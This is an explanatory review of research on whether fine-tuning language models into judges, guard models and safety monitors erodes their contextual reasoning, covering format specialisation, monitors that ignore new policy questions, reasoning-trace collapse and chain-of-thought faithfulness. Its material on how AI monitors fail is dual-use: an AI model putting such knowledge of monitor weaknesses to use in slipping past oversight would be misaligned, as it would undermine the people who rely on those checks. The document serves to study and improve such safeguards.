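# Does fine-tuning a language model for classification erode its contextual reasoning?

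## What is the difference between training a judge and prompting one?

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates text, for example by deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful or whether a summary agrees with its source. Developers use judges to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, score new models, and produce feedback for training other models. They usually make a judge in one of two ways. They can describe the task to a general-purpose model in its prompt, the text the model receives as input. This prompted general model keeps its existing weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Or they can fine-tune a model, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. This changes its weights. A model fine-tuned to rate, compare or classify text is a specialised judge. A specialised judge that labels prompts, replies or an AI agent's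 actions as safe or unsafe is a guard model.

Training on a single kind of task is narrow fine-tuning, and assigning labels is about as narrow as tasks get. A general model can adapt to instructions and examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Training on a million examples that all end in "safe" or "unsafe" might erode that ability. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as erosion and partly on which models one compares.

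### How a model produces a verdict

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. When the model acts as a judge, it continues a prompt that calls for a verdict, and a program reads the label from the continuation. Some judges first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, which becomes part of the input for predicting the label. Others give the label immediately. A prompt for judging medical advice in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) requires exactly one of three words, with no explanation.

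The program can also read a score instead of a label. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's early guard model, for which "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens. The probability the model gives to "unsafe" as its first output token therefore serves as a risk score, and an operator can choose how high it must be before the system blocks content.

The alternative is a small extra layer called a classification head. Just before it predicts a token, a model has turned its input into a long list of numbers called the last hidden state. Ordinarily a final layer converts that list into one score for each token in the vocabulary, but a classification head converts it into one score per label. In the simplest case the head computes p = softmax(Wh), where h is the hidden state, W is a learned matrix with one row per label, and softmax rescales the scores into probabilities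 that sum to one.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards that Alibaba's Qwen Team built both ways. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes its label as text once the reply is complete. Qwen3Guard-Stream uses classification heads to give a verdict at every token while the chatbot is still writing, and its average performance is about two points lower. A head can output only its labels, so it can't explain its verdict or answer a different question. Instructions in the prompt can still affect it because they change h, but only if training has taught the head to use them.

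### One borderline case, two judges

Suppose a user writes that she is a nurse and asks how much paracetamol in a day would be dangerous for an adult. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) mentions a nurse's question about overdose thresholds as typical of legitimate requests that share their vocabulary with harmful ones. The chatbot replies with a figure and a sentence about liver damage, and does not suggest consulting anyone. The operator's short policy, adapted from one in *CourtGuard* (2026), prohibits replies that recommend medical actions or declare a treatment safe without admitting uncertainty or pointing to a professional. It allows general and educational information. The chatbot's reply is educational, but it also implies that smaller doses are safe, so careful people could disagree about whether it breaks the policy.

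A prompted general model receives the policy, the question, the reply and an instruction on how to answer. Everything relevant to the missing caveat is in its input. If the operator adds a line to that input saying that all users are hospital staff, the verdict can change. Rules supplied at the time of judging form an in-context policy.

Qwen3Guard-Gen receives the same question and reply inside a standard template. The template defines three verdicts (safe, unsafe, and "controversial" for content whose risk depends on context or audience) and lists harm categories. These include suicide and self-harm but not medical advice without a caveat, so the operator's rule is missing from the input. The verdict depends instead on what the guard learned about overdose questions from its training examples. "Controversial" would be a reasonable verdict here, but it would not be based on the operator's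 rule.

The input guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) receives even less. It is given only the user's message, and its rules are present only in what it learned during training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that traditional classifiers are never given the policy and have to infer it from the differences between examples that people labelled safe and unsafe. To change the policy, the developer must retrain the classifier.

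Fine-tuning can teach a model to use its context as well as to neglect it. Llama Guard's prompt includes descriptions of the harm categories, and Inan and colleagues trained the model to follow them. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the correct label to "safe", so the correct label depended on which categories the prompt listed. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to apply whatever policy the prompt contains.

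### What happens in fine-tuning, and where the labels come from

For each training example, the training program computes a loss and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The main alternative is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix, of size m × n, and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one of size m × r and one of size r × n, where r is small. Training changes only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, whereas LoRA with r = 16 adjusts about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA reduced the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

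Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains the intuition behind LoRA, which is that it seems wasteful to use a trillion weights to store what a model learns from a comparatively tiny dataset. Because the original weights stay frozen, an operator who keeps the adapter separate can switch it off and recover the old model. With the adapter on, the model's behaviour may still have changed for the worse, although *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA models stay closer to their pretrained knowledge than fully fine-tuned models, which fit the training data more tightly.

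The labels come from people or from a stronger model. For Llama Guard, Meta's red team (staff who probe models for harmful behaviour) labelled 13,997 prompts and replies, and three quarters of these went into training. Qwen3Guard-Gen needed over 1.19 million samples, which would be impractical to label by hand. The Qwen Team had larger Qwen models vote on the unlabelled ones, and the voted labels agreed well with human labels on a small set.

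A specialised judge learns to draw the line where its labellers drew it, even where they were mistaken. The mix of training examples also affects where the line falls. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, the resulting model became more permissive and moved some borderline items from unsafe to safe. The team used this effect by training pairs of models on different mixes, without changing any written rule, and labelling items "controversial" where the two models disagreed.

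### What judges assess, and how to score the judges

*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of language-model judges by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), lists six attributes that such judges assess. Most of the judgments relevant here concern quality, factuality or safety. Judging quality, meaning how helpful or well written a response is, requires some criterion of merit. Judging factuality means deciding whether the evidence supports a statement, so the judge usually needs a source document or search results. Judging safety depends on a policy.

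Judges also differ in format. In single scoring, the judge gives one text a score or a label. In pairwise choice, it picks the better of two responses to a question. The order of the responses tends to affect its choice. Li and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count contradictory answers as a tie.

The usual measure for pairwise choice is accuracy, the share of correct verdicts. Accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate a guard, because missing a harmful text and blocking a harmless one are different errors with different consequences. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives results for a guard made from BERT, a small language model from 2018, with a classification head. The published rates correspond to the following counts for every 100 harmful and 100 harmless items.

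| | Flag if score is above 0.48 | Flag if score is above 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 86 | 100 |
| Harmful, missed | 14 | 0 |
| Harmless, flagged | 6 | 59 |
| Harmless, passed | 94 | 41 |

At the higher threshold, the guard classifies 180 of 200 items correctly, an accuracy of 90%. It flags 86% of the harmful items (its detection rate, or recall) and wrongly flags 6% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Of the 92 items it flags, 86 are harmful, a precision of 93%. F1, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R), is 0.90. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-positive rate to 59%, and F1 falls to 0.77.

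The model is the same in both columns, so a gap between two judges may reflect where somebody set a threshold, and readers can't tell from an F1 score alone. Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. If only 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, the same guard at the higher threshold would catch 86 of them and wrongly flag 594 others, so its precision would drop from 93% to about 13%.

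### Three meanings of "erode"

Fine-tuning a model to judge might make it lose unrelated abilities. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities through new training catastrophic forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured it by training BERT on several language tasks in turn and retesting the earlier ones. Under full fine-tuning, performance on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 percentage points on average over five runs. With LoRA it fell by 0.6 points. However, LoRA's final average accuracy across all the tasks was also lower, at 59.5% against 64.5% for full fine-tuning. Forgetting may not matter for a safety filter, which doesn't need unrelated abilities such as writing poems.

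A more serious possibility is that the model stops responding to instructions and context while it judges. In an extreme form, called format specialisation, a fine-tuned model gives its training-style output whatever it is asked. In a less obvious case, Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on matched pairs, each with one prompt, a safe reply and an unsafe reply. The guard judged both replies correctly in 13.9% of pairs. A guard that judged by the prompt alone would score zero, because it would give both replies the same verdict. The researchers traced the fault to the training data, in which only 2.2% of unsafe replies contained any safe text before the harm began, so the guard could do well in training without using the reply. They then trained it further on 106,043 replies designed to break this shortcut and averaged the old and new weights. The average F1 over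 six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective, because a model trained only to predict a label can rely on whichever fragment predicts it best. The HaloGuard result fits that account, but it also suggests that better data can fix much of the problem. Strictly speaking, the result does not show erosion, because Lenin and colleagues compared two versions of a trained guard. Their figures do not show whether the underlying model would have told the paired replies apart if suitably prompted.

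In the third meaning, a judge may do well in-domain, on data resembling its training set, but badly out-of-domain. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on mathematical answers from newer, stronger models after training them on answers from older, weaker ones. Every judge was less accurate on the newer answers. What the judges had learned did not carry over to these answers, though they had lost nothing since training.

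### Two experiments that answer different questions

To find out whether fine-tuning damaged a model, an experimenter gives the model the same test, with the same prompts, before and after fine-tuning. Size, architecture and original training are identical, so a difference beyond chance comes from the fine-tuning, though different data or settings might do less harm or more. A newly attached classification head gives meaningless output until someone trains it, so for guards that use one, the nearest substitute for the "before" model is the underlying model with a prompt. That comparison changes the output method along with the weights.

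Much of the literature compares a small fine-tuned judge with a large prompted model. Singh and colleagues, for instance, note that specialised judges have matched larger prompted ones. This comparison is useful to a developer choosing between two products, but it provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning erodes contextual reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training data and cost.

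Suppose a small model scores 60 when prompted and 80 after fine-tuning, while a large prompted model scores 85. The large model is the better judge, but fine-tuning greatly improved the small one. Now suppose that on rules absent from its training data, the small model scores 60 before fine-tuning and 45 after. Fine-tuning has made it worse at applying unfamiliar rules, and comparing it with the large model on familiar rules would not reveal this. Even if the small model scored higher in that comparison, the harm could still exist, because a model can lose flexibility and still do better on the task it was trained for. Some studies include both kinds of comparison. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), for example, compares the fine-tuned models with their own untuned versions and with a general model, gpt-5-thinking, in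 a single table.

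## What do language models lose when they are trained to output labels?

Researchers have compared language models before and after training them either to output labels or to answer questions. The label experiments apply directly to models used as judges, but the question-answering experiments are relevant only to the extent that a short answer resembles a label.

### "True" as the answer to a trivia question

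An early experiment found an almost total loss. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion weights, on the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) task. Each of the 2,490 training examples pairs a passage with a statement, and the correct answer is "True" if the passage implies the statement and "False" if it doesn't.

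The researchers gave the model eight other tasks before and after training. In the one-shot tests below, each prompt included one worked example, which a model capable of in-context learning could use to work out what kind of answer to give. The last column gives results for a remedy the researchers devised. RTE and CB scores are accuracies, trivia scores are exact matches, and the other two measure overlap with a reference text.

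| Test | Before | Standard fine-tuning | Two-stage fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the trained task) | 47.65 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
| CB (true, false or neither) | 46.43 | 73.21 | 66.07 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| Web Questions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
| XSum (summaries) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| English to German | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |

As the model's accuracy on RTE rose, its question answering got much worse. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to TriviaQA questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its responses to translation prompts were also "True" or "False". When given an article about Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix and asked for a one-sentence summary, the fine-tuned model wrote "True". The original model wrote a summary, but it incorrectly named the race as the British Grand Prix.

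This is format specialisation, and another result shows that it can have little to do with knowledge. When the researchers instead trained mT5 on OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice test with answers A to D, its score on WiC, a true-or-false task, fell from 49.69% to zero. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model can't have been answering "True" or "False".

The effect begins very early in training, when the model is mostly learning the format of the answers and has not yet learned how to choose between them. Wang and colleagues shuffled the RTE labels so that the model could learn only that answers are "True" or "False". They then compared the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, for the real and shuffled data. At the start the two were almost identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. By step 400, when nearly all outputs had the new format, the similarity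 had dropped to about 0.2.

Their remedy, ProMoT, takes advantage of this order. The first stage freezes the model's weights and trains a soft prompt, a list of 100 numerical vectors placed before the input, which comes to encode most of the format. The second stage freezes the soft prompt, keeps it attached, and trains the model. Afterwards, an operator attaches the soft prompt for the trained task and removes it for anything else. The model learned RTE slightly better than under standard fine-tuning, and its trivia score was intact. Separating the stages matters, since training the soft prompt and the model together left the TriviaQA score at 0.75.

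So mT5 could learn to classify without losing its ability to answer questions, which means the collapse came from the standard fine-tuning method and not from learning the task itself. It is less clear how much of this applies to today's judges. mT5 had no prior training in following instructions and was weak at answering questions to begin with. T5 XXL, an English-language relative, collapsed in the same way, and its TriviaQA score fell from 34.15 to 0.02. The researchers' only test on a decoder-only model, the design behind most current chatbots, used PaLM 8B and trained it to translate. Its TriviaQA score still fell, but by much less, from 44.69 to 37.09.

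### Labels transfer better to other labels than to prose

In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning for classification with fine-tuning for text generation, using the decoder-only model Llama-2-7B. They trained separate copies of the model on classification tasks (sentiment, paraphrase detection and textual inference) and generation tasks (writing summaries and questions). Each training set had 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples.

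On unfamiliar datasets for the same type of task, the paraphrase and inference models beat the original Llama-2 and the sentiment models roughly matched it, but the models trained to write summaries and questions did worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the range of possible outputs explains the difference. A sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews needs the same two labels for film reviews, so it can apply what it learned to the new domain. A model trained to summarise news in one sentence must produce a different kind of text when it summarises a scientific peer review.

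However, their scoring method may account for part of the gap. For classification, they took the most probable of the permitted labels as the model's answer, so a model couldn't fail by writing something irrelevant, as it could when writing a summary.

That protection disappeared when they gave classification-trained models a generation task. Scores for summaries and questions fell almost to zero, because the models mostly wrote labels. This replicates format specialisation in a newer type of model, but the effect depended partly on the prompt. All the prompts had begun with the same marker, which might have led a model to treat every input as its training task. With more distinct prompts, the sentiment model began to produce usable summaries, so it had not lost the ability to summarise, although it still failed to write questions.

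One of their results bears more directly on contextual reasoning. The original Llama-2 generally improved as the prompt included more worked examples, while the fine-tuned models gained little from them and often did worse than with none. A model that has trained on thousands of examples may have little to learn from four more, which could explain the lack of improvement but not why the examples sometimes hurt. Even so, the fine-tuned models without examples beat the original with examples on most in-domain tests.

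Models can be fine-tuned with worked examples in the prompt to preserve their ability to use such examples. This helped the generation models on unfamiliar data. The classification models generally did worse on their own task than after ordinary fine-tuning, though they were less prone to answer generation prompts with labels. Yang and colleagues suspect that the worked examples, which display all the possible labels, led the models to copy a label instead of reading the text.

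### A null result and what it missed

The most relevant recent experiment is in Martin and Roger's *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models with LoRA to read a conversation and output a single token, 1 or 0. In the main task, the token indicated whether the user was seeking help with a cyberattack or similar harm. The prompt stated the criteria, and only the final token counted towards the loss.

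They trained Qwen3-8B on 42,000 such examples, then retested it on two general benchmarks. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Benchmark | Before | After 42,000 one-token labels |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.854 | 0.856 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.595 | 0.596 |

The differences are well within the margin of error. The model followed general instructions as well as it had before fine-tuning, and it did not answer everything with 1 or 0.

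IFEval can detect damage from other kinds of fine-tuning. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that IFEval scores fell by roughly 8 to 15 points after models were fine-tuned on new knowledge, while scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), one method of fine-tuning on science questions lowered Llama-3-8B's IFEval score by 18.9 points and Qwen3-4B's by 5.7. Standard fine-tuning on another task cut the average length of Qwen3-4B's IFEval responses from about 1,721 characters to 572. Such drops in score may partly come from models learning to write shorter responses. Computing the training loss on one token gives a model much less opportunity to learn a new writing style, which may be why Martin and Roger saw no damage.

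How much a model loses also depends on the training method. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, lowered their scores on other tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model generates as it trains, improved scores on the target task without a noticeable drop on other tasks.

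Martin and Roger did find damage when they tested the cyber-harm classifier on inputs closer to its training data. They gave it conversations like those it was trained on, but asked whether the user was French. The classifier kept answering yes for the harmful conversations, whereas the model would have answered correctly before fine-tuning. They call this "sticking". They also found "overflowing", where the classifier applied a broader rule than the prompt specified. When asked only about cyberattacks, it also flagged chemical harms and misinformation.

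Sticking is the clearest evidence here that training on labels can erode contextual reasoning. The untuned model could answer the simple question in the prompt, but the tuned model did not. It is also the failure that operators should worry about, because they usually keep the same users and the same kind of traffic when they revise a policy. IFEval did not detect it, presumably because IFEval prompts are very different from conversations about hacking. A good score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will follow a new rule on familiar material.

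The loss also depended on the question and the input. Rephrasing the original classification question or asking for "yes" or "no" instead of 1 or 0 did not change performance. Agent transcripts differed enough from the training conversations that the classifier did not get stuck on its trained task. When the researchers asked the cyber-harm classifier whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody had requested, it achieved 75% of the improvement that training directly on agent transcripts would have brought. Further training on ordinary instruction-following examples largely removed both failures but slightly reduced performance on the trained task.

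Some abilities improved. Qwen3 can either answer immediately or write out its reasoning first, and Martin and Roger trained it only to answer immediately. When they let Qwen3-8B reason before scoring, its AUC rose from 0.84 before training on cyber-harm labels to 0.94 afterwards. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Summaries of agent transcripts also became more likely to describe dangerous actions as suspicious. These results come from a few tasks and mostly one family of models, but they show that training on bare labels does not always make a model worse at reasoning about the same subject.

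### Reasoning after training on bare answers

Other experiments test how training on data without any chain of thought affects a model's own chain of thought. They use question answering rather than classification, though some come close to classification because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. But "B" means something different in each question, whereas "unsafe" always means the same thing, so a model can't do well by learning a boundary between the questions answered "A" and those answered "B".

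In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical and common-sense multiple-choice questions without reasoning steps. They also trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but included worked steps because training on answers alone did not improve accuracy. They then asked every model to reason step by step.

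All three models became less accurate on GSM8K when reasoning in this way. The losses were greatest in Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, and persisted when the researchers varied the size of its LoRA adapter. The reasoning could also become repetitive. On a medical question about a man with a painful eye, the original Llama wrote six distinct steps and concluded that he had herpes simplex keratitis, but then chose the option for herpes zoster. The fine-tuned version wrote in step after step that he had pain, blurry vision or both and needed immediate attention.

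Lobo and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the degree to which the written steps influence the final answer. They did this in three ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked for an answer. If the answer matched the original one, the missing steps had apparently made no difference.
- They replaced the later steps with meaningless filler and applied the same test.
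- They paraphrased steps. Here a matching answer counts in the model's favour, because it suggests that the logic mattered more than the wording.

After fine-tuning on medical or common-sense questions, Llama's answers generally stayed the same more often when its reasoning was cut short or replaced with filler, and on average stayed the same less often when its reasoning was paraphrased. Both changes suggest less faithful reasoning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little. However, GPT-4's answers had often stayed the same after cuts even before fine-tuning, so its results were stable partly because much of its reasoning had never affected its answers. The researchers caution that these measures are at an early stage. An answer may stay the same after a cut simply because the question was easy.

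They conjecture that larger models need smaller changes to their weights to learn a new task. The pattern fits, but they also fine-tuned the models differently, using LoRA on their own equipment for a compressed version of Llama and OpenAI's service for the GPT models.

### When the reasoning disappears

Newer reasoning models are trained to write a reasoning trace, a chain of thought between special markers, before every answer. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested whether such models still write traces after fine-tuning on data without them. They used LoRA to train four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on 2,674 chemistry questions with answers that gave an explanation and then a conclusion. Every 100 steps, they retested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and programming.

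They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and could be separated from the answer. This doesn't measure whether the reasoning was right.

The training data had no traces, so the researchers had to choose how to format answers without them. Qwen3-8B's default template inserts an empty trace before each training answer. The alternative is to leave out the trace markers. The researchers also tested three variants meant to keep the model producing traces. Two used loss masking, which excludes chosen tokens from the loss so the model isn't trained to reproduce them. The third, distillation, filled in most of the missing traces with ones written by GPT-5-mini. The results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, were as follows.

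| Training variant | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| Empty trace (default) | 54.1 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 60.2 |
| No markers | 52.3 | 0.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Empty trace masked | 42.8 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Empty trace and prompt masked | 45.1 | 83.0 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| Distilled traces | 50.8 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

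With the default template, chemistry accuracy nearly doubled, but the share of responses with a valid trace fell to about 10% by step 400 and to zero by step 700. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this loss. Part of the accuracy gain may have come from the model finishing its responses, since 27% of the original model's chemistry responses broke off before completing the trace.

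Both forms of masking kept most of the traces, but chemistry accuracy was about 9 to 11 points lower than under the default. These figures have intervals of about 7 points either way, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Distillation came closer to preserving both the traces and the accuracy, but it requires a stronger model to write the traces.

The published rates suggest that the fall in mathematics accuracy under the default template came mostly from reasoning traces that Qwen3-8B began and never finished, rather than from responses that skipped reasoning. When the model wrote a valid trace, it answered 98.4% of the problems correctly, which accounts for about 59 of the 79.5 points of accuracy. Another 18.2% of responses broke off in mid-trace and gave no usable answer. The remaining 20 points must therefore have come from the 21.7% of responses with an empty trace, which means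 that well over 90% of those were correct. They may have done so well because the chemistry data had taught the model to include an explanation in the answer.

The quality of the surviving traces barely changed. GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 mathematics traces correct before fine-tuning and 92 of 100 afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore mainly changed how often this model reasoned properly, not how well it did so.

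The collapse occurred in more than one model size and subject. Qwen3-14B also lost its valid chemistry traces while improving at chemistry, and all three remedies preserved them, though Twist and colleagues ran each variant of that experiment only once. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code, the loss tended to be greatest in the subject they had trained it on. If the same holds for judges, their reasoning would be most at risk on the material they judge.

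The other models in the study behaved less uniformly. Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid traces for chemistry but still wrote them for nearly all mathematics problems. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained with empty traces still wrote a valid trace for every mathematics problem, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%, so either its reasoning or the step from reasoning to answer had become worse. Masking the empty trace raised accuracy only to 71.7%, and masking the prompt as well raised it to 77.5%.

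Olmo-3-7B was the main exception. It learned little chemistry, and under its default format its mathematics accuracy fell from 96.5% to 41.4%. It still began its traces but often stopped before completing them, usually well short of the length limit. Distillation, which best protected Qwen3-8B's traces, made this worse and left accuracy at 21.1%. The researchers could not establish why.

Training a judge to output only a label creates a similar incentive, because data that go straight to the verdict do not encourage a model to keep reasoning. Yet Martin and Roger trained the same Qwen3-8B on bare labels and found it better at judging with reasoning. The results may differ because Martin and Roger computed the loss only on the label, so training never rewarded their model for producing an empty trace. Twist and colleagues' masking works in much the same way. This explanation is tentative because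 Martin and Roger did not report how often valid traces appeared, but it suggests that a developer can train a judge on labels and keep its reasoning available. Losing traces may not matter for a filter that must answer immediately, but it does for a judge that is supposed to work through an unfamiliar policy before deciding.

### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

The experiments so far measure what fine-tuning removes. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can use information as flexibly when it learns it through fine-tuning as when it reads it in the prompt. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts caused interference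 and the documents overlapped.

One set described fictional celebrities. In training, a name such as Daphne Barrington always came before the description, "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. Gemini was almost always right when the documents were in its prompt, but after fine-tuning on them it was almost always wrong, scoring far below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers found that it always preferred names that had followed a description in training, which the correct names never had. As with sticking, the model followed a pattern from training instead of answering the question.

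Learning from the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with invented words, and described it in 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed statements, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts in the articles. Learning from the prompt was still better for reversals and simple deductions. When the model had to draw conclusions about a category from a single fact about it, both methods did poorly.

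These results do not show that fine-tuning damaged Gemini, and they did not involve classification. The training data stated facts, whereas a guard is usually trained on labeled cases. The results are relevant to judges because a judge must also draw conclusions from information, in this case a policy. In a preliminary experiment closer to this task, the model was taught an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, then tested on combinations of rules it had not seen together. It again did better with prompting than with fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples.

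Lampinen and colleagues also had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data improved results throughout, and in many of the hierarchy tests it beat putting the original documents in the prompt. Fine-tuning's weakness therefore came partly from what the training examples left unstated. The researchers tested only one model, and their invented words may have made reading from the prompt harder than it would be with ordinary text.

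## Why does the loss happen, and which training methods limit it?

Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that a model uses for everything else. When a developer trains a judge on bare labels, the training program computes the loss on one or two tokens per example, so nothing in the loss registers what happens to translation or trivia. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) writes out the objective that a developer would ideally minimise:

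(average loss on the new task) + (average loss on general data)

In practice the second term is hard to include. Developers rarely have the general data that gave the model its abilities, and the two terms can pull the weights in different directions.

The effect of the first term alone is easiest to see when only the model's last layer learns. That layer's score for token *a*, called a logit, is the product of a row of weights w_a and the hidden state h. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, give the change that one training example makes to each row:

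w_a ← w_a + η (1[a is the correct token] − p_a) h

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and p_a is the token's current probability. The correct label's row moves towards h, and every other row moves away from h in proportion to its token's probability. On another input with hidden state h′, the logit of token *a* shifts by η (1[a is correct] − p_a) times the dot product of h and h′. That product is large when the model represents the two inputs similarly, so the side effects should be strongest on inputs that resemble the training data. This would explain why Martin and Roger's classifier ignored a new question about familiar conversations while its IFEval score stayed the same. The formula is only a first approximation for a real judge, because fine-tuning usually changes deeper layers too, which changes h.

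### Masked abilities and lost ones

Suppose a model is answering a trivia question. The right answer has logit 3, the two label tokens "safe" and "unsafe" have logit 0, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore. Softmax gives the right answer a probability of e³ / (e³ + 2) = 20.1 / 22.1, or 0.91. Now suppose that training on labels adds 5 to both label logits on every input. The probability of the right answer falls to e³ / (e³ + 2e⁵) = 20.1 / 316.9, or 0.06, and the model will nearly always print a label.

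Yet the right answer still has logit 3, and the tokens other than the labels keep their order. If a program forbids the two labels, the right answer ranks first again, so the ability is masked. If training had also pushed the right answer's logit below that of some wrong answer, forbidding the labels would produce the wrong answer, and the ability would be lost, at least for that question.

One way to test whether a fine-tuned model still has an ability it seems to have lost is to forbid it from outputting the labels. Another is to make the prompt look less like the training data, which recovered summaries but not question-writing in Yang and colleagues' sentiment model. A third is to retrain the model briefly on material that doesn't contain the missing answers. If those answers come back, the model must still have had them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgotten abilities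 returned after a little retraining. They also cite a proposal by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that a fine-tuned model often infers the wrong task from its input, so a well-chosen prompt can undo the forgetting.

The first test doesn't work for the judges that matter most here. When Martin and Roger asked their classifier whether a user was French, the correct output was one of the two trained labels, so forbidding those labels would have revealed nothing. They also found that ordinary instruction-following examples largely removed the fault. This suggests that fine-tuning masked the model's ability to recognize a French user, since such examples are unlikely to have taught it.

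An operator who needs a masked ability but doesn't know how to unmask it still can't use it. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning cut general scores by 33.2 points on average, and notes that the damage is worse when one request needs both old and new abilities. In one of its benchmarks, a model must solve a mathematics problem and write the solution in, say, lower-case letters only, so a model that has lost either skill fails the whole item. A judge model applying an unfamiliar rule also needs both kinds of ability, its trained ability to recognize harm and the general ability to read the rule.

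### Damage from correct labels

Liang and colleagues show that fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when the labels are correct. In their model, several tokens express each of two answers, much as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all answer the same sum. The teacher is always right but uses some wordings more often than others, and supervised fine-tuning copies this pattern along with the answers. If the teacher uses one wording for most "yes" answers but spreads its "no" answers across several, the most common "yes" token can outscore every "no" token on inputs where the answer is no.

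One proof shows that a linear classifier with perfect accuracy on an earlier task makes errors on that task after a limited amount of supervised training, while reinforcement learning that rewards any correct wording keeps its accuracy perfect. The errors disappear if supervised training continues long enough in small enough steps. The proof and the accompanying simulations cover only a linear classifier, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown.

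In these equations, the drift depends on how unevenly the teacher chooses among the possible wordings of an answer. If a judge has exactly one token for each verdict, each answer has only one wording, so this source of forgetting disappears. It would return if the judge learned to write explanations.

### What fine-tuning does to attention

In-context learning depends on attention, the part of the network that lets a token draw on earlier tokens. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches a second token's key determines how much of the second's value the first token receives. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) worked out how fine-tuning affects queries, keys and values in a model simple enough to solve exactly, in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*.

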